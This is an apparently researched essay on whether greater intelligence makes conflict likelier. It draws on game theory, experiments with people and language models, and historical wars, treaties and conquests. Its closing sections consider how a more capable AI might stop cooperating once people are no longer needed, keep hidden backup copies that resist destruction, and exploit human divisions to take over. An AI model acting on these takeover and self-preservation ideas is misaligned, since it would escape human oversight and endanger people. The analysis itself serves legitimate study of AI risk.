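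*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes penalties that grow with the size of the disagreement. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus a further half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51. Without this second penalty, an agent could demand 70 per cent, knowing that failure would leave it no worse off than a modest demand. If the agents' claims add up to less than the whole pie, backup commitments divide the rest.

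With both penalties, each agent ends up with 47 per cent, so an overlap of 2 points destroys 6 per cent of the pie. By the same rule, two agents that each claim 60 per cent are left with 20 per cent each, and two that each claim two-thirds are left with nothing. The method keeps small disagreements from becoming disasters, but it depends on the agents already having similar ideas of a fair share.

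## Foresight and repeated dealings: theory and experiments with people

Agents that cannot bind themselves may still keep a bargain if they expect to deal with each other again, because a betrayal now can bring retaliation later. Foresight can therefore help prevent conflict. But an agent that looks far enough ahead may see a point after which retaliation no longer matters.

### The threat to stop cooperating

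Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Both agents use a strategy that economists call grim trigger, which means that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever.

An agent that defects against grim trigger gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. The agent gives each round *δ* times the weight of the one before, where *δ* reflects both its patience and the chance of another round. The later losses add up to 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is at least 2 when *δ* is at least one half. If *δ* is lower, the agent gives later rounds too little weight for the threat to work.

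Foresight makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium. The choice between grim trigger and constant defection is a stag hunt. Agents that care more about the future need less trust to start cooperating. If *δ* is 0.6, an agent should choose grim trigger only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If *δ* is 0.75, 20 per cent is enough, and if it is 0.9, about 6 per cent.

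### A known last round

Now suppose both agents know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. Nobody can punish a betrayal in round 100, so both defect then. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens before it, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 99. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Two agents that follow it get 100 each instead of 300. Agents that could look only a few rounds ahead would not notice the problem until near the end.

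Besides foresight, the argument requires that both agents know the number of rounds, know that the other knows it, and so on. Abraham Neyman shows in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that even a very small departure from this shared knowledge makes cooperation possible.

Limits on memory can have the same effect. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman assumes the players know the number of rounds and care only about their own payoffs, but that their strategies can't be too complex. One way to model this is to treat each strategy as a machine with a limited number of internal states. Grim trigger needs only two, one for "no betrayal yet" and one for "betrayed". A machine that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in round 100 needs 100 states, because it has to count the rounds.

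A machine limited to 99 states can first betray grim trigger in round 99 at the latest. If it does, it gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in the next, so it is no better off. Two machines using grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium and cooperate in every round.

Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to machines that have enough states to count the rounds. Cooperation remains possible in long games if the limit on the number of states, for at least one machine, grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. A computer with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>*m*</sup> states, so it can count to 100 with only seven bits, and it meets Neyman's condition only if its memory in bits is small compared with the number of rounds. Bounded memory is therefore unlikely to stop modern computers from betraying each other at the end of a short series of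 dealings.

### A small doubt about the other player

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues give a different explanation in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982). Their players can reason perfectly but are slightly unsure about each other's options, motives or behaviour.

Suppose A thinks that B will either defect in all 100 rounds or play tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying A's previous move. If A always defects, it gets 104 against tit for tat and 100 against a constant defector. If A cooperates until B defects, it gets 300 against tit for tat and 99 against a constant defector. Cooperating is better if A thinks tit for tat is more than about 0.5 per cent likely.

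B may be a calculating player who is willing to defect. But if B defects early, A will know that B is not playing tit for tat and will stop cooperating. B therefore does better by imitating tit for tat for most of the game and defecting only near the end. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested this model in an experiment with people and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

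If agents were certain of each other's rationality, they would lose this reason to cooperate. Agents that could read each other perfectly might then do worse than agents that could not, unless they used that ability to make the conditional promises described earlier. But the doubt can be small. By the same calculation, A needs to think tit for tat about 6 per cent likely in a game of 10 rounds, but only 0.05 per cent likely in a game of 1,000.

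### Chess players and the growing pile of money

Chess players are used to reasoning backwards from a future position, so economists have studied them to test whether this skill undermines cooperation. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass while a pile of money grows. The table shows the payoffs in one version.

| When the game stops | First player gets | Second player gets |
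|---|---|---|
| Move 1 (first player) | $4 | $1 |
| Move 2 (second player) | $2 | $8 |
| Move 3 (first player) | $16 | $4 |
| Move 4 (second player) | $8 | $32 |
| Move 5 (first player) | $64 | $16 |
| Move 6 (second player) | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | $256 | $64 |

At move 6, the second player gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, and so should stop. The first player can foresee this, and so should stop at move 5. Applying the same reasoning to each earlier move, which is called backward induction, implies that the first player should stop immediately and take $4. But in a 1992 experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey, only about 5 per cent stopped at the first move.

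Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69 per cent of highly ranked chess players stopped at the first move when they played each other, as did every Grandmaster, the highest rank in chess. They attributed this to the players being rational and believing that their opponents were too. Chess players stopped at the first move less often when they faced students in a laboratory.

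In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) followed the same procedure as closely as they could at two American chess tournaments and got almost the opposite result. Only 3.9 per cent of first players stopped immediately, and none of the 16 Grandmasters did. Of the players who reached move 6, 37 per cent passed, although this was certain to lose them $64.

The same people played a game that tests backward induction without involving trust. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. A player who reaches 10 can always reach 20, 30 and so on up to 100. In 57 per cent of pairs, one player reached 10 and then every later multiple of 10. When the players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on, and only 13 per cent of pairs solved the game at the first opportunity.

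Fifteen people played both versions without a mistake, so they could clearly reason backwards. Between them, they had ten chances to stop the centipede game at the first move, and they passed every time. They must have passed for some reason other than an inability to reason backwards.

One such consideration was money, since first players who passed at move 1 earned an average of $44.85, compared with $4 for stopping. Passing is the better choice in a group where most people pass, although stopping is right against an opponent who will stop at the next move. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the players may have been used to cooperating, since tournament players often agree to draws or to share prize money. One Grandmaster said he would have stopped against an enemy who might use the money to hurt him, but that he could trust this opponent as a friend.

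This does not explain why the chess players in the earlier study behaved so differently. Together, the two experiments suggest that skill at backward induction does not determine whether people cooperate, and that their expectations of each other matter more.

### Groups sorted by intelligence

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested the effect of intelligence more directly in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. Students at a British university took the Raven test, which asks people to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Two days later, those with higher scores played in one group and those with lower scores in another. The researchers didn't tell the students how the groups were formed, and when they asked about 100 participants afterwards, only one or two guessed that it was by intelligence.

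The students played for 45 minutes. After each round, they had a 75 per cent chance of playing another with the same partner. Otherwise, they began a new game with someone else. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12.

Cooperation rates were similar at first, but they gradually rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring ones. Proto and colleagues then tried other games to find out when intelligence makes a difference.

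| Game | One-round gain from breaking a cooperative pattern | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | Higher scorers cooperated far more |
| A version of Chicken | 4 | Higher scorers compromised more |
| Stag hunt | None | No clear difference |
| Battle of the sexes | None | Similar payoffs, but higher scorers took turns more often |

In the battle of the sexes, the two players must settle on one of two outcomes. Each outcome pays one player 48 and the other 25, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The fair solution is to take turns. Higher scorers found this solution sooner, but once a pair had begun to alternate, higher and lower scorers kept to it equally well.

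The large differences appeared only where breaking the pattern brought a small immediate gain and a larger loss later. Proto and colleagues attribute them mainly to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. Lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which fit none of the strategies people seemed to be using. Psychologists call a similar failure goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but does not apply it.

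Even rare mistakes can have a large effect. If each player defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, 92 per cent of four-round games will be free of mistakes, but if the rate is 5 per cent, only 66 per cent will be. Each mistake gives the partner a reason to retaliate and to trust the next partner less.

In the last five games, an estimated 44 per cent of lower scorers always defected, compared with 4 per cent of higher scorers. Even in the lower-scoring groups, a player could expect to earn less by always defecting (about 29 units a round) than by cooperating conditionally (about 36). Higher scorers also played more rounds in the time available, but the difference between the groups remained when Proto and colleagues compared players with equal experience.

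Higher scorers were not simply kinder. Both groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or felt good, and higher scorers were, if anything, more likely to punish a defector. When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one higher-scoring session. In theory, the threat to stop cooperating would still have been enough to sustain cooperation, because with these payoffs *δ* needs to be only 0.08. But for cooperation to seem worthwhile, a player would have needed to think the partner was at least 38 per cent likely to cooperate conditionally, compared with 16 per cent in the original version.

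In other sessions, Proto and colleagues sorted people by personality. More agreeable people initially cooperated about 10 percentage points more, but the gap shrank with experience. More conscientious people cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious about trusting a partner who might defect. Intelligence had a more lasting effect than either trait.

Cooperation also depended on who was in the group. Lower-scoring groups cooperated about 14 percentage points less than groups that mixed people of all scores, while higher-scoring groups cooperated about as much as mixed ones. In *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*, the same researchers again found more cooperation in mixed groups. Higher scorers seem to have taught others to cooperate by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. But later work by the same team suggests that higher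 scorers do this only if their partners don't make too many mistakes, and otherwise stop cooperating.

### When players know each other's scores

Participants in those mixed groups did not know their partners' scores. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of disclosing them. In half of the conditions, each player saw a chart with their own Raven score and their partner's approximate score. The experiment involved 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt, 100 of whom played the same prisoner's dilemma as before.

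Showing the scores reduced cooperation in the first round of each game by about 12 percentage points. Players who knew they had outscored their partner were less willing to cooperate, especially when the gap was large. The evidence for lower scorers was mixed, although they also became less cooperative when the gap was large. Lower scorers earned about 2.3 units less in these first rounds than when scores were hidden, while higher scorers' caution did not significantly raise their own earnings. In a 2021 version of the paper, Lambrecht and colleagues report that higher scorers eventually learned that defecting did not pay.

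Higher scorers may have expected their partners to misunderstand the game, or to cooperate whatever happened and so be easy to exploit. Their estimated strategies give some support to the first explanation. When they knew they had the higher score, more of them used tit for tat, which forgives a partner who returns to cooperation, and fewer used grim trigger. This makes sense if they expected their partners to make mistakes.

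In the battle of the sexes, higher scorers pressed for their preferred outcome about 6 percentage points more often when they could see the scores, but they didn't achieve it more often because the two players more often failed to agree. Lower scorers reached their own preferred outcome less often and earned less.

Lambrecht and colleagues then cut the smaller payoff from 25 to 12, which made giving way a greater sacrifice. When scores were visible, higher scorers no longer pressed harder, and agreement did not fall. Lower scorers reached their preferred outcome about 5 percentage points more often than when scores were hidden. The researchers suggest that the larger stakes made lower scorers less willing to give way, and that higher scorers anticipated this.

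The two lines of research are compatible. People who score higher tend to cooperate more with each other, but knowing that a partner is less able can make them less trusting and more demanding. General information about ability may do less harm. In two early sessions, Proto and colleagues told participants their own score and the session average, and cooperation did not seem to change.

### Beyond the human range

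All these experiments compared people with other people, mostly students, whose differences in intelligence are tiny compared with the gap between a person and a far more capable AI. In the sorted groups, intelligence helped mainly by reducing mistaken defections, and that benefit is limited. Across all players, only about 2.5 per cent of choices that followed mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma were mistaken defections, so an agent that never made this mistake would cooperate only slightly more than the best human groups.

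Greater capability could have a larger effect by changing the game. The students could gain only 2 units by defecting, and their partners could always retaliate. Suppose an agent in the game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 could try to disable its partner permanently. If the attack succeeded, the agent would get 5 in every later round. If it failed, both would defect for ever and get 1 each a round. A patient agent should attack if it thinks its chance of success is above one half. Caring more about the future would no longer protect the partner, because the attacker would keep its gains for as long as cooperation would have lasted.

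Trade offers people less protection if an AI will soon stop needing them, because that moment is like the known last round of a repeated game. Doubts about the AI's motives could keep cooperation going for a while, as in the model by Kreps and colleagues, but only if people still had something to offer that gave the AI a reason to protect its reputation.

Of these experiments, the one with visible scores is the closest to dealings between people and more capable AI systems, because both sides would know about the gap. It suggests that knowing about the gap can damage cooperation even when neither side benefits. But the students had to guess from a test score how a stranger would behave. An AI that could predict people's choices directly might recognise a reliable partner, however limited that person's reasoning, or might be better at picking out those who would give way. Lower scorers did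 best when they were unwilling to accept a very small share, and their refusal mattered because it left the higher scorer with nothing too. People would have the same protection against an AI only as long as the AI also lost something when they refused.

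## Historical cases: what wars, arms control and conquest show

The students in the experiments played for small stakes and could always retaliate. In wars and conquests, the stakes were higher and the losing side could not always retaliate. But each happened only once, and historians disagree about the causes. A case can still test a mechanism if the records could have contradicted it. For example, if fear of a first strike caused a war, leaders' papers should show that they thought a short delay would be ruinous.

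### July 1914

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A month later, Austria-Hungary, backed by Germany, declared war on Serbia. Russia mobilised its army to support Serbia, and within days Germany had declared war on Russia and France and invaded Belgium.

In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) argues that a mistake about military technology made every other danger worse. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, but European leaders believed that attackers had the advantage. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove this mathematically. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute each, the difference grows to 10,000, so Foch concluded that faster guns help the attacker. He did not account for attackers having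 to cross open ground while defenders shoot from cover.

In 1914, some leaders feared mobilising second. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, warned the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up its reserves. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, feared that Germany would mobilise in secret and seems to have thought that Russia could do the same, but the German ambassador then arrived at his ministry with one of the red posters announcing Russia's mobilisation. Rivals noticed most secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and took a day or two to respond, so Van Evera puts the greatest possible head start at two to four days. He concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

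The evidence for preventive war is more direct. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent by 1917 and was building railways towards the German border. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor, later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and recalled the army's claim that Germany could avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. Van Evera traces this motive to the same mistaken belief that attacking was easy, because a larger Russian army was a mortal threat only if that was true.

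Lieber's *The New History of World War I* rejects much of this account. It uses newer evidence to argue that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, expected it to be long and bloody, and were not acting out of fear that their enemies would attack first. If so, 1914 is a poor example of pre-emption. Prevention could still explain the timing, since a government that wants to dominate Europe also has reason to act before its main rival grows stronger.

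Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, notes that all the great powers on the continent thought 1914 was a good year to fight. This raises a different problem, because if power was shifting from Germany to Russia, Russia should have preferred to wait. According to SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, Snyder's answer is that worries about alliances and conditions at home shaped each government's calculations. A model with two players, each treated as a single decision-maker, leaves out alliances and domestic conditions.

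Any verdict on 1914 is provisional. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes a century of debate in which no consensus has lasted long. Levy and Vasquez point out in *The Outbreak of the First World War* that a case that helped inspire a theory is a doubtful test of that theory. But if Van Evera is right, better understanding would have reduced both dangers. Leaders who knew how strong defenders were could have let a rival mobilise first, and Germany would have had less to fear from a larger Russian army.

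### Counting rising powers

The political scientist Graham Allison looked for a general pattern in such shifts of power. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* presents his evidence, sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The name refers to the Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote that Athens's rise and the fear it caused in Sparta made war inevitable.

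In the earliest of the four peaceful cases, the pope was something like an outside enforcer. After Columbus reached the Americas in 1492, Spain and Portugal came close to war over the new lands. Pope Alexander VI proposed a dividing line, Portugal refused it, and in 1494 the two agreed on a line further west. They kept to it even after Spain turned out to have a much better share of the Americas. Neither could easily fight another war, and the pope could excommunicate a king who defied him, which would have undermined his right to rule.

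Critics doubt that the other cases yield a meaningful rate. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* claims to seek every relevant case rather than a sample, which would avoid selection bias, but concedes that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. Researchers at New York University who re-examined the project found no formal definition of a "rising" or "ruling" power, so nobody can tell whether the list is complete.

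Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, identifies several cases missing from Allison's list. Japan's economy overtook those of Britain, France and Germany without a war, and China's has since overtaken all four. The list also omits some wars, including the Spanish-American War and the Opium Wars. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, adds that Allison selected pairs of states that were already antagonists. Hanania compares this to picking out the most aggressive people in a bar, counting their fights, and using the result to predict whether any two strong people will fight.

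Allison's project has listed fourteen more candidates, of which only seven ended in war. Adding them changes the count from 12 wars in 16 cases to 19 in 30. If war and peace were equally likely, the chance of at least 12 wars in 16 cases would be about 4 per cent, and the chance of at least 19 in 30 would be about 10 per cent. Among the cases since 1950, Hanania counts one war in seven.

The length of the rivalries matters too. Two states with a 2 per cent chance of going to war each year would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one war in fifty years. Some of Allison's rivalries, such as the one between the Ottomans and the Habsburgs, lasted for generations. A high count of wars might therefore reflect long exposure to an ordinary risk. The project also has no comparison group of great powers whose relative strength was stable.

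Chan also disputes which power was rising in 1914. Chan sees a strong Germany attacking Russia before Russia could catch up, whereas the usual account has a rising Germany challenging Britain. Chan's account fits Powell's model, in which a declining side strikes early. If it is right, the size and speed of the shift in power would matter more than the moment when one power overtakes another.

### When knowing more made war likelier

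Secrecy explains some wars less well than it first appears to. In the simplest bargaining models, a state that knows exactly what its rival would accept always concedes it rather than fight. Powell argues that Britain's conduct before the Second World War does not fit this pattern. Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of Hitler's aims. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, a senior British official thought that Hitler might want only a little more. By late August 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating him.

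A commitment problem explains this better. Czechoslovakia's border defences and arms industry were sources of power, so each concession made Germany's next demand harder to resist. Better information about Hitler in 1936 might have led to an earlier and perhaps smaller war.

Long civil wars support the same conclusion. Powell cites Fearon's finding that, of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After several years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and determination. Uncertainty therefore probably does not explain why these wars lasted so long, though it may have helped to start them.

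### How the Cold War stayed cold

The United States and the Soviet Union studied each other closely, had little trust in each other and could each destroy the other. They backed opposing sides in many wars, and Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans over Korea, but neither country attacked the other's territory. Capable and suspicious rivals therefore do not always end up in all-out war.

In the 1950s, a surprise attack might have worked. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that Soviet missiles could destroy much of the US bomber force on the ground. Both sides later put missiles in hardened silos and submarines, which gave them a second-strike force, meaning one that could survive an attack and retaliate. If an attacker destroyed 95 per cent of 1,000 warheads, the remaining 50 could still ruin dozens of cities. Such a force raises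 the other side's strike threshold. Its owner also need not fire at the first warning, because it can still retaliate later. In 1972, the two governments agreed to limit missile defences, since a side that could shoot down the 50 surviving warheads might be tempted to strike first.

Inspections addressed the fear of cheating. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited sites at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country. The Soviet factory made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors were allowed to X-ray part of what left the plant. This let them identify the missile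 without examining its whole design, which is the kind of limited disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton's model requires.

Inspection made cheating easier to detect, but it could not keep either government in the INF Treaty. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union signed, with some stressing the pressure of American missiles in Europe and others Mikhail Gorbachev's new aims. If Gorbachev's aims were decisive, verification helped two governments that already wanted a deal and might have done little otherwise.

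The hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to reduce misunderstanding. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the two sides used public broadcasts to save time. The hotline, a direct teleprinter link, opened the next year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why US aircraft were flying towards the scene. A false message would have been just as easy to send, but this one could still be informative because neither side wanted a war over a mistake.

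These arrangements did not remove the danger. In October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Witness accounts differ, but in some the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. Historians still argue about whether a NATO exercise that November seriously alarmed Soviet leaders.

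The absence of a nuclear war is therefore limited evidence of safety. Two rivals facing a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war each year would still have a 64 per cent chance of getting through 45 years without one. It is also uncertain whether nuclear weapons kept the peace. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that memories of the Second World War and general satisfaction with its outcome would have prevented another world war anyway. The Cold War does refute the claim that mutual suspicion must *quickly* lead to war, and it shows that rivals can change the incentives without first trusting each other.

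### Conquest and broken treaties

The European conquest of the Americas is the most common analogy for a meeting between people and a more capable AI. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with 168 men. Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a small group can seize a large region with only a modest lead in technology and strategy.

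The Spaniards had steel, horses and ocean-going ships, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done. There is no good evidence that Spaniards were cleverer than the people they conquered, so greater individual intelligence does not explain these victories. The analogy is therefore about accumulated capability, and historians disagree about how much even that mattered.

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) gives disease a large role. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor and many of the defenders before the final siege. An epidemic may also have killed the previous Inca ruler, whose sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Andrés Reséndez, in *The Other Slavery* (2016), puts more weight on forced labour, at least in the Caribbean. Smallpox is first clearly recorded there in 1518, after most of the people of Hispaniola had died.

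Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises the role of the Spaniards' local allies. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs joined the siege of Tenochtitlan, far outnumbering the Spaniards. They were fighting a familiar oppressor with the help of a newcomer whose future power they could not easily foresee. Tlaxcala obtained lasting privileges from the Spanish crown, but most peoples who joined the invaders fared worse.

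Other European ventures help separate these causes. In Asia, where Europeans brought no comparable epidemic, the Portuguese captured ports such as Goa and Malacca but did not conquer the great inland states. In tropical Africa, malaria killed many Europeans, and for centuries they mostly stayed near the coast. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans of this period usually lacked military superiority over major Asian and African powers and often had to defer to them. Disease and local divisions therefore seem to explain much of the difference between Mexico and India, though better ships and weapons helped the Europeans in both.

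In North America, bargains between colonists and Native peoples often broke down as the balance of power changed. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how French colonists and Native peoples around the Great Lakes traded and compromised for generations because neither could command the other. That arrangement collapsed after the War of 1812, when Native nations lost British support. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney similarly argue that settlers who had to do their own fighting often preferred to negotiate for land, but that war became more common once a standing army made it easier for them to seize it.

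In 1868, the United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota in the Treaty of Fort Laramie. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874, and three years later Congress took the land. The treaty required the consent of three-quarters of adult Lakota men, but the government got signatures from only about a tenth. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation, which the Lakota have refused because they want the land back. The Cherokee had won an important case in the same court in 1832, but soldiers still forced them west six years later.

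Native leaders often predicted such betrayals, so understanding the other side's intentions better would not have been enough. They lacked the power to punish broken promises. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights faces the same problem in reverse. Property and contract law can protect a weaker party, but in these cases the officials who controlled the army had little to lose by ignoring the law.

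### Ants, bees and horses

People who expect a powerful AI to ignore human interests sometimes remark that we do not trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks that we would if we could tell them what we want and what we would pay. Ants could help us by cleaning pipes, chasing other insects out of crops or leaving our houses when asked. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day.

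An AI could talk to us, so this obstacle would not apply. Even a simple offer, such as "move and we won't kill you", can leave both sides better off than a fight. Honeyguides, wild African birds that lead people to bees' nests, support Grace's point. In Mozambique, honey-hunters attract the birds with a special call, then take the honey and leave them the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016) found in an experiment that the call raised the chance of a bird guiding the hunters from about a third to about two-thirds.

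Grace acknowledges that ants can do things we can't, whereas AI systems might eventually do everything people do, which is less reassuring. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors had replaced most of them. Farmers could communicate with horses well enough, but no longer needed their work.

A broader argument from nature is that species with conflicting aims seldom try to exterminate each other. Some benefit each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because both benefit, as the wolves find rodents more easily near the herd and may keep other predators away. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Other species avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, or barely interact, like people and most plankton. On this view, greater capability would make cooperation and avoidance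 easier as well as attack, so it gives no reason to expect more extermination.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because greater capability may make some options easier by more than others. The examples also come from species that still exist, so they leave out relationships that ended in extinction. Indifference can be deadly when the stronger party wants the same land. People have destroyed many rainforest species without hostility towards them. The argument shows that a difference in goals is not enough to predict a war, but some outcomes without war would still be disastrous for people.

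### Has war declined as knowledge has grown?

If greater understanding made people more peaceful, war might have become rarer over the centuries. Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that most kinds of violence have declined, and credits stronger states, trade and the spread of reasoning, among other causes. Great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War.

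In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller disputes the claim that war is declining. He finds no steady decline over the past two centuries in how often states use force against each other, although the rate fell after the Cold War, and no decline in how deadly wars become once they start. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so we can infer little about the next enormous war from a long quiet period. If major wars began at random at an average of two per century, there would still be a 25 per cent chance of none in seventy years.

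Even a clear decline would not isolate the effect of knowledge, because over the same centuries economies grew richer and countries developed new institutions and nuclear weapons. The two deadliest wars of the twentieth century also began among some of the most scientifically advanced countries.

### What carries over to artificial agents

Hidden backups are a close counterpart to second-strike forces. An AI with copies in many places would be hard to destroy in one attack, so both it and its rival would have less reason to strike first. But hidden copies would also make disarmament harder to verify. INF inspectors could count missiles and monitor a factory gate, whereas a copy of an AI fits on portable storage. Large data centres are easier to find, so an agreement that limits computing power would be closer to the INF Treaty than one that limits software.

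Crises between automated systems may not leave time for second thoughts. Petrov had minutes to question an alarm, and the hotline worked because leaders could wait for a reply, but automated systems might respond to each other within seconds. They could exchange messages just as fast, but a thousand copies of one system might all misread a warning in the same way, leaving none to disagree as Arkhipov did.

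In some ways, the conquest analogy understates the danger from AI. Spanish colonists had a reason to keep some of the people they conquered alive, because they depended on their labour. An AI with capable robots might have no such need. Disease could once again affect only one side, since an engineered virus would harm people but not computers. But an early AI would depend on power stations and chip factories that people run, while Cortés could live off the land.

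Divisions among people could help an AI as much as divisions in Mexico helped the Spanish. An AI would not have to defeat humanity as a whole if rival governments or companies competed for its help, each more worried about a familiar enemy than about the AI. People could also exploit divisions among AI systems, which may have reason to fear one another if their goals differ. People and AI systems would both be able to learn from these earlier cases, which the Tlaxcalans could not do.

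## Language models in social dilemmas: whether more capable models cooperate less

Researchers can rerun the same dispute between language models many times and change one thing about the agents, which they can't do with historical cases. Many of these experiments use social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. Some early results suggested that better reasoning makes models more selfish, which would support part of the claim that greater intelligence makes conflict inevitable.

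### An early warning from a public goods game

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents running on the same model play a 15-round game. In each round, every agent chose one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's common pool. The researchers multiplied each pool by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members. With all seven agents in one group, each token contributed became 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. In one of the two groups, members could also pay 1 token to give another member 1 token or to take 3 away.

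Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in an earlier experiment. Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less, from 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Most of these averages come from five runs, but o1-preview and the highest setting of o3-mini had only one run each.

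Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models justified their choices. Agents that became more cooperative often wrote about the good of the group, while those that stopped cooperating wrote more often about free-riding and Nash equilibria. The prompt did not state a goal, so each model had to guess whether it should try to win. A model trained on problems with a single right answer may have treated the game as that kind of problem.

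The o3-mini results complicate this conclusion. As the model's reasoning setting rose from low to high, its contributions increased from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0 a round. It also punished more often relative to rewarding. At the highest setting, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. More reasoning went with larger contributions but also more destructive punishment, though a single run is weak evidence. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these models.

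### When selfish play is the right answer

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. In one-round games, the five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, almost always chose the selfish action. Gemini 3 Flash did so with its reasoning switched on or off, so reasoning just before the choice was not the cause. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that non-reasoning models also act selfishly because developers now train them on text produced by reasoning models.

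An agent that cares only about its own points should defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, so these models answered the question in the prompt correctly. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, partly out of confusion. It sometimes worked out that the selfish action was best but then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

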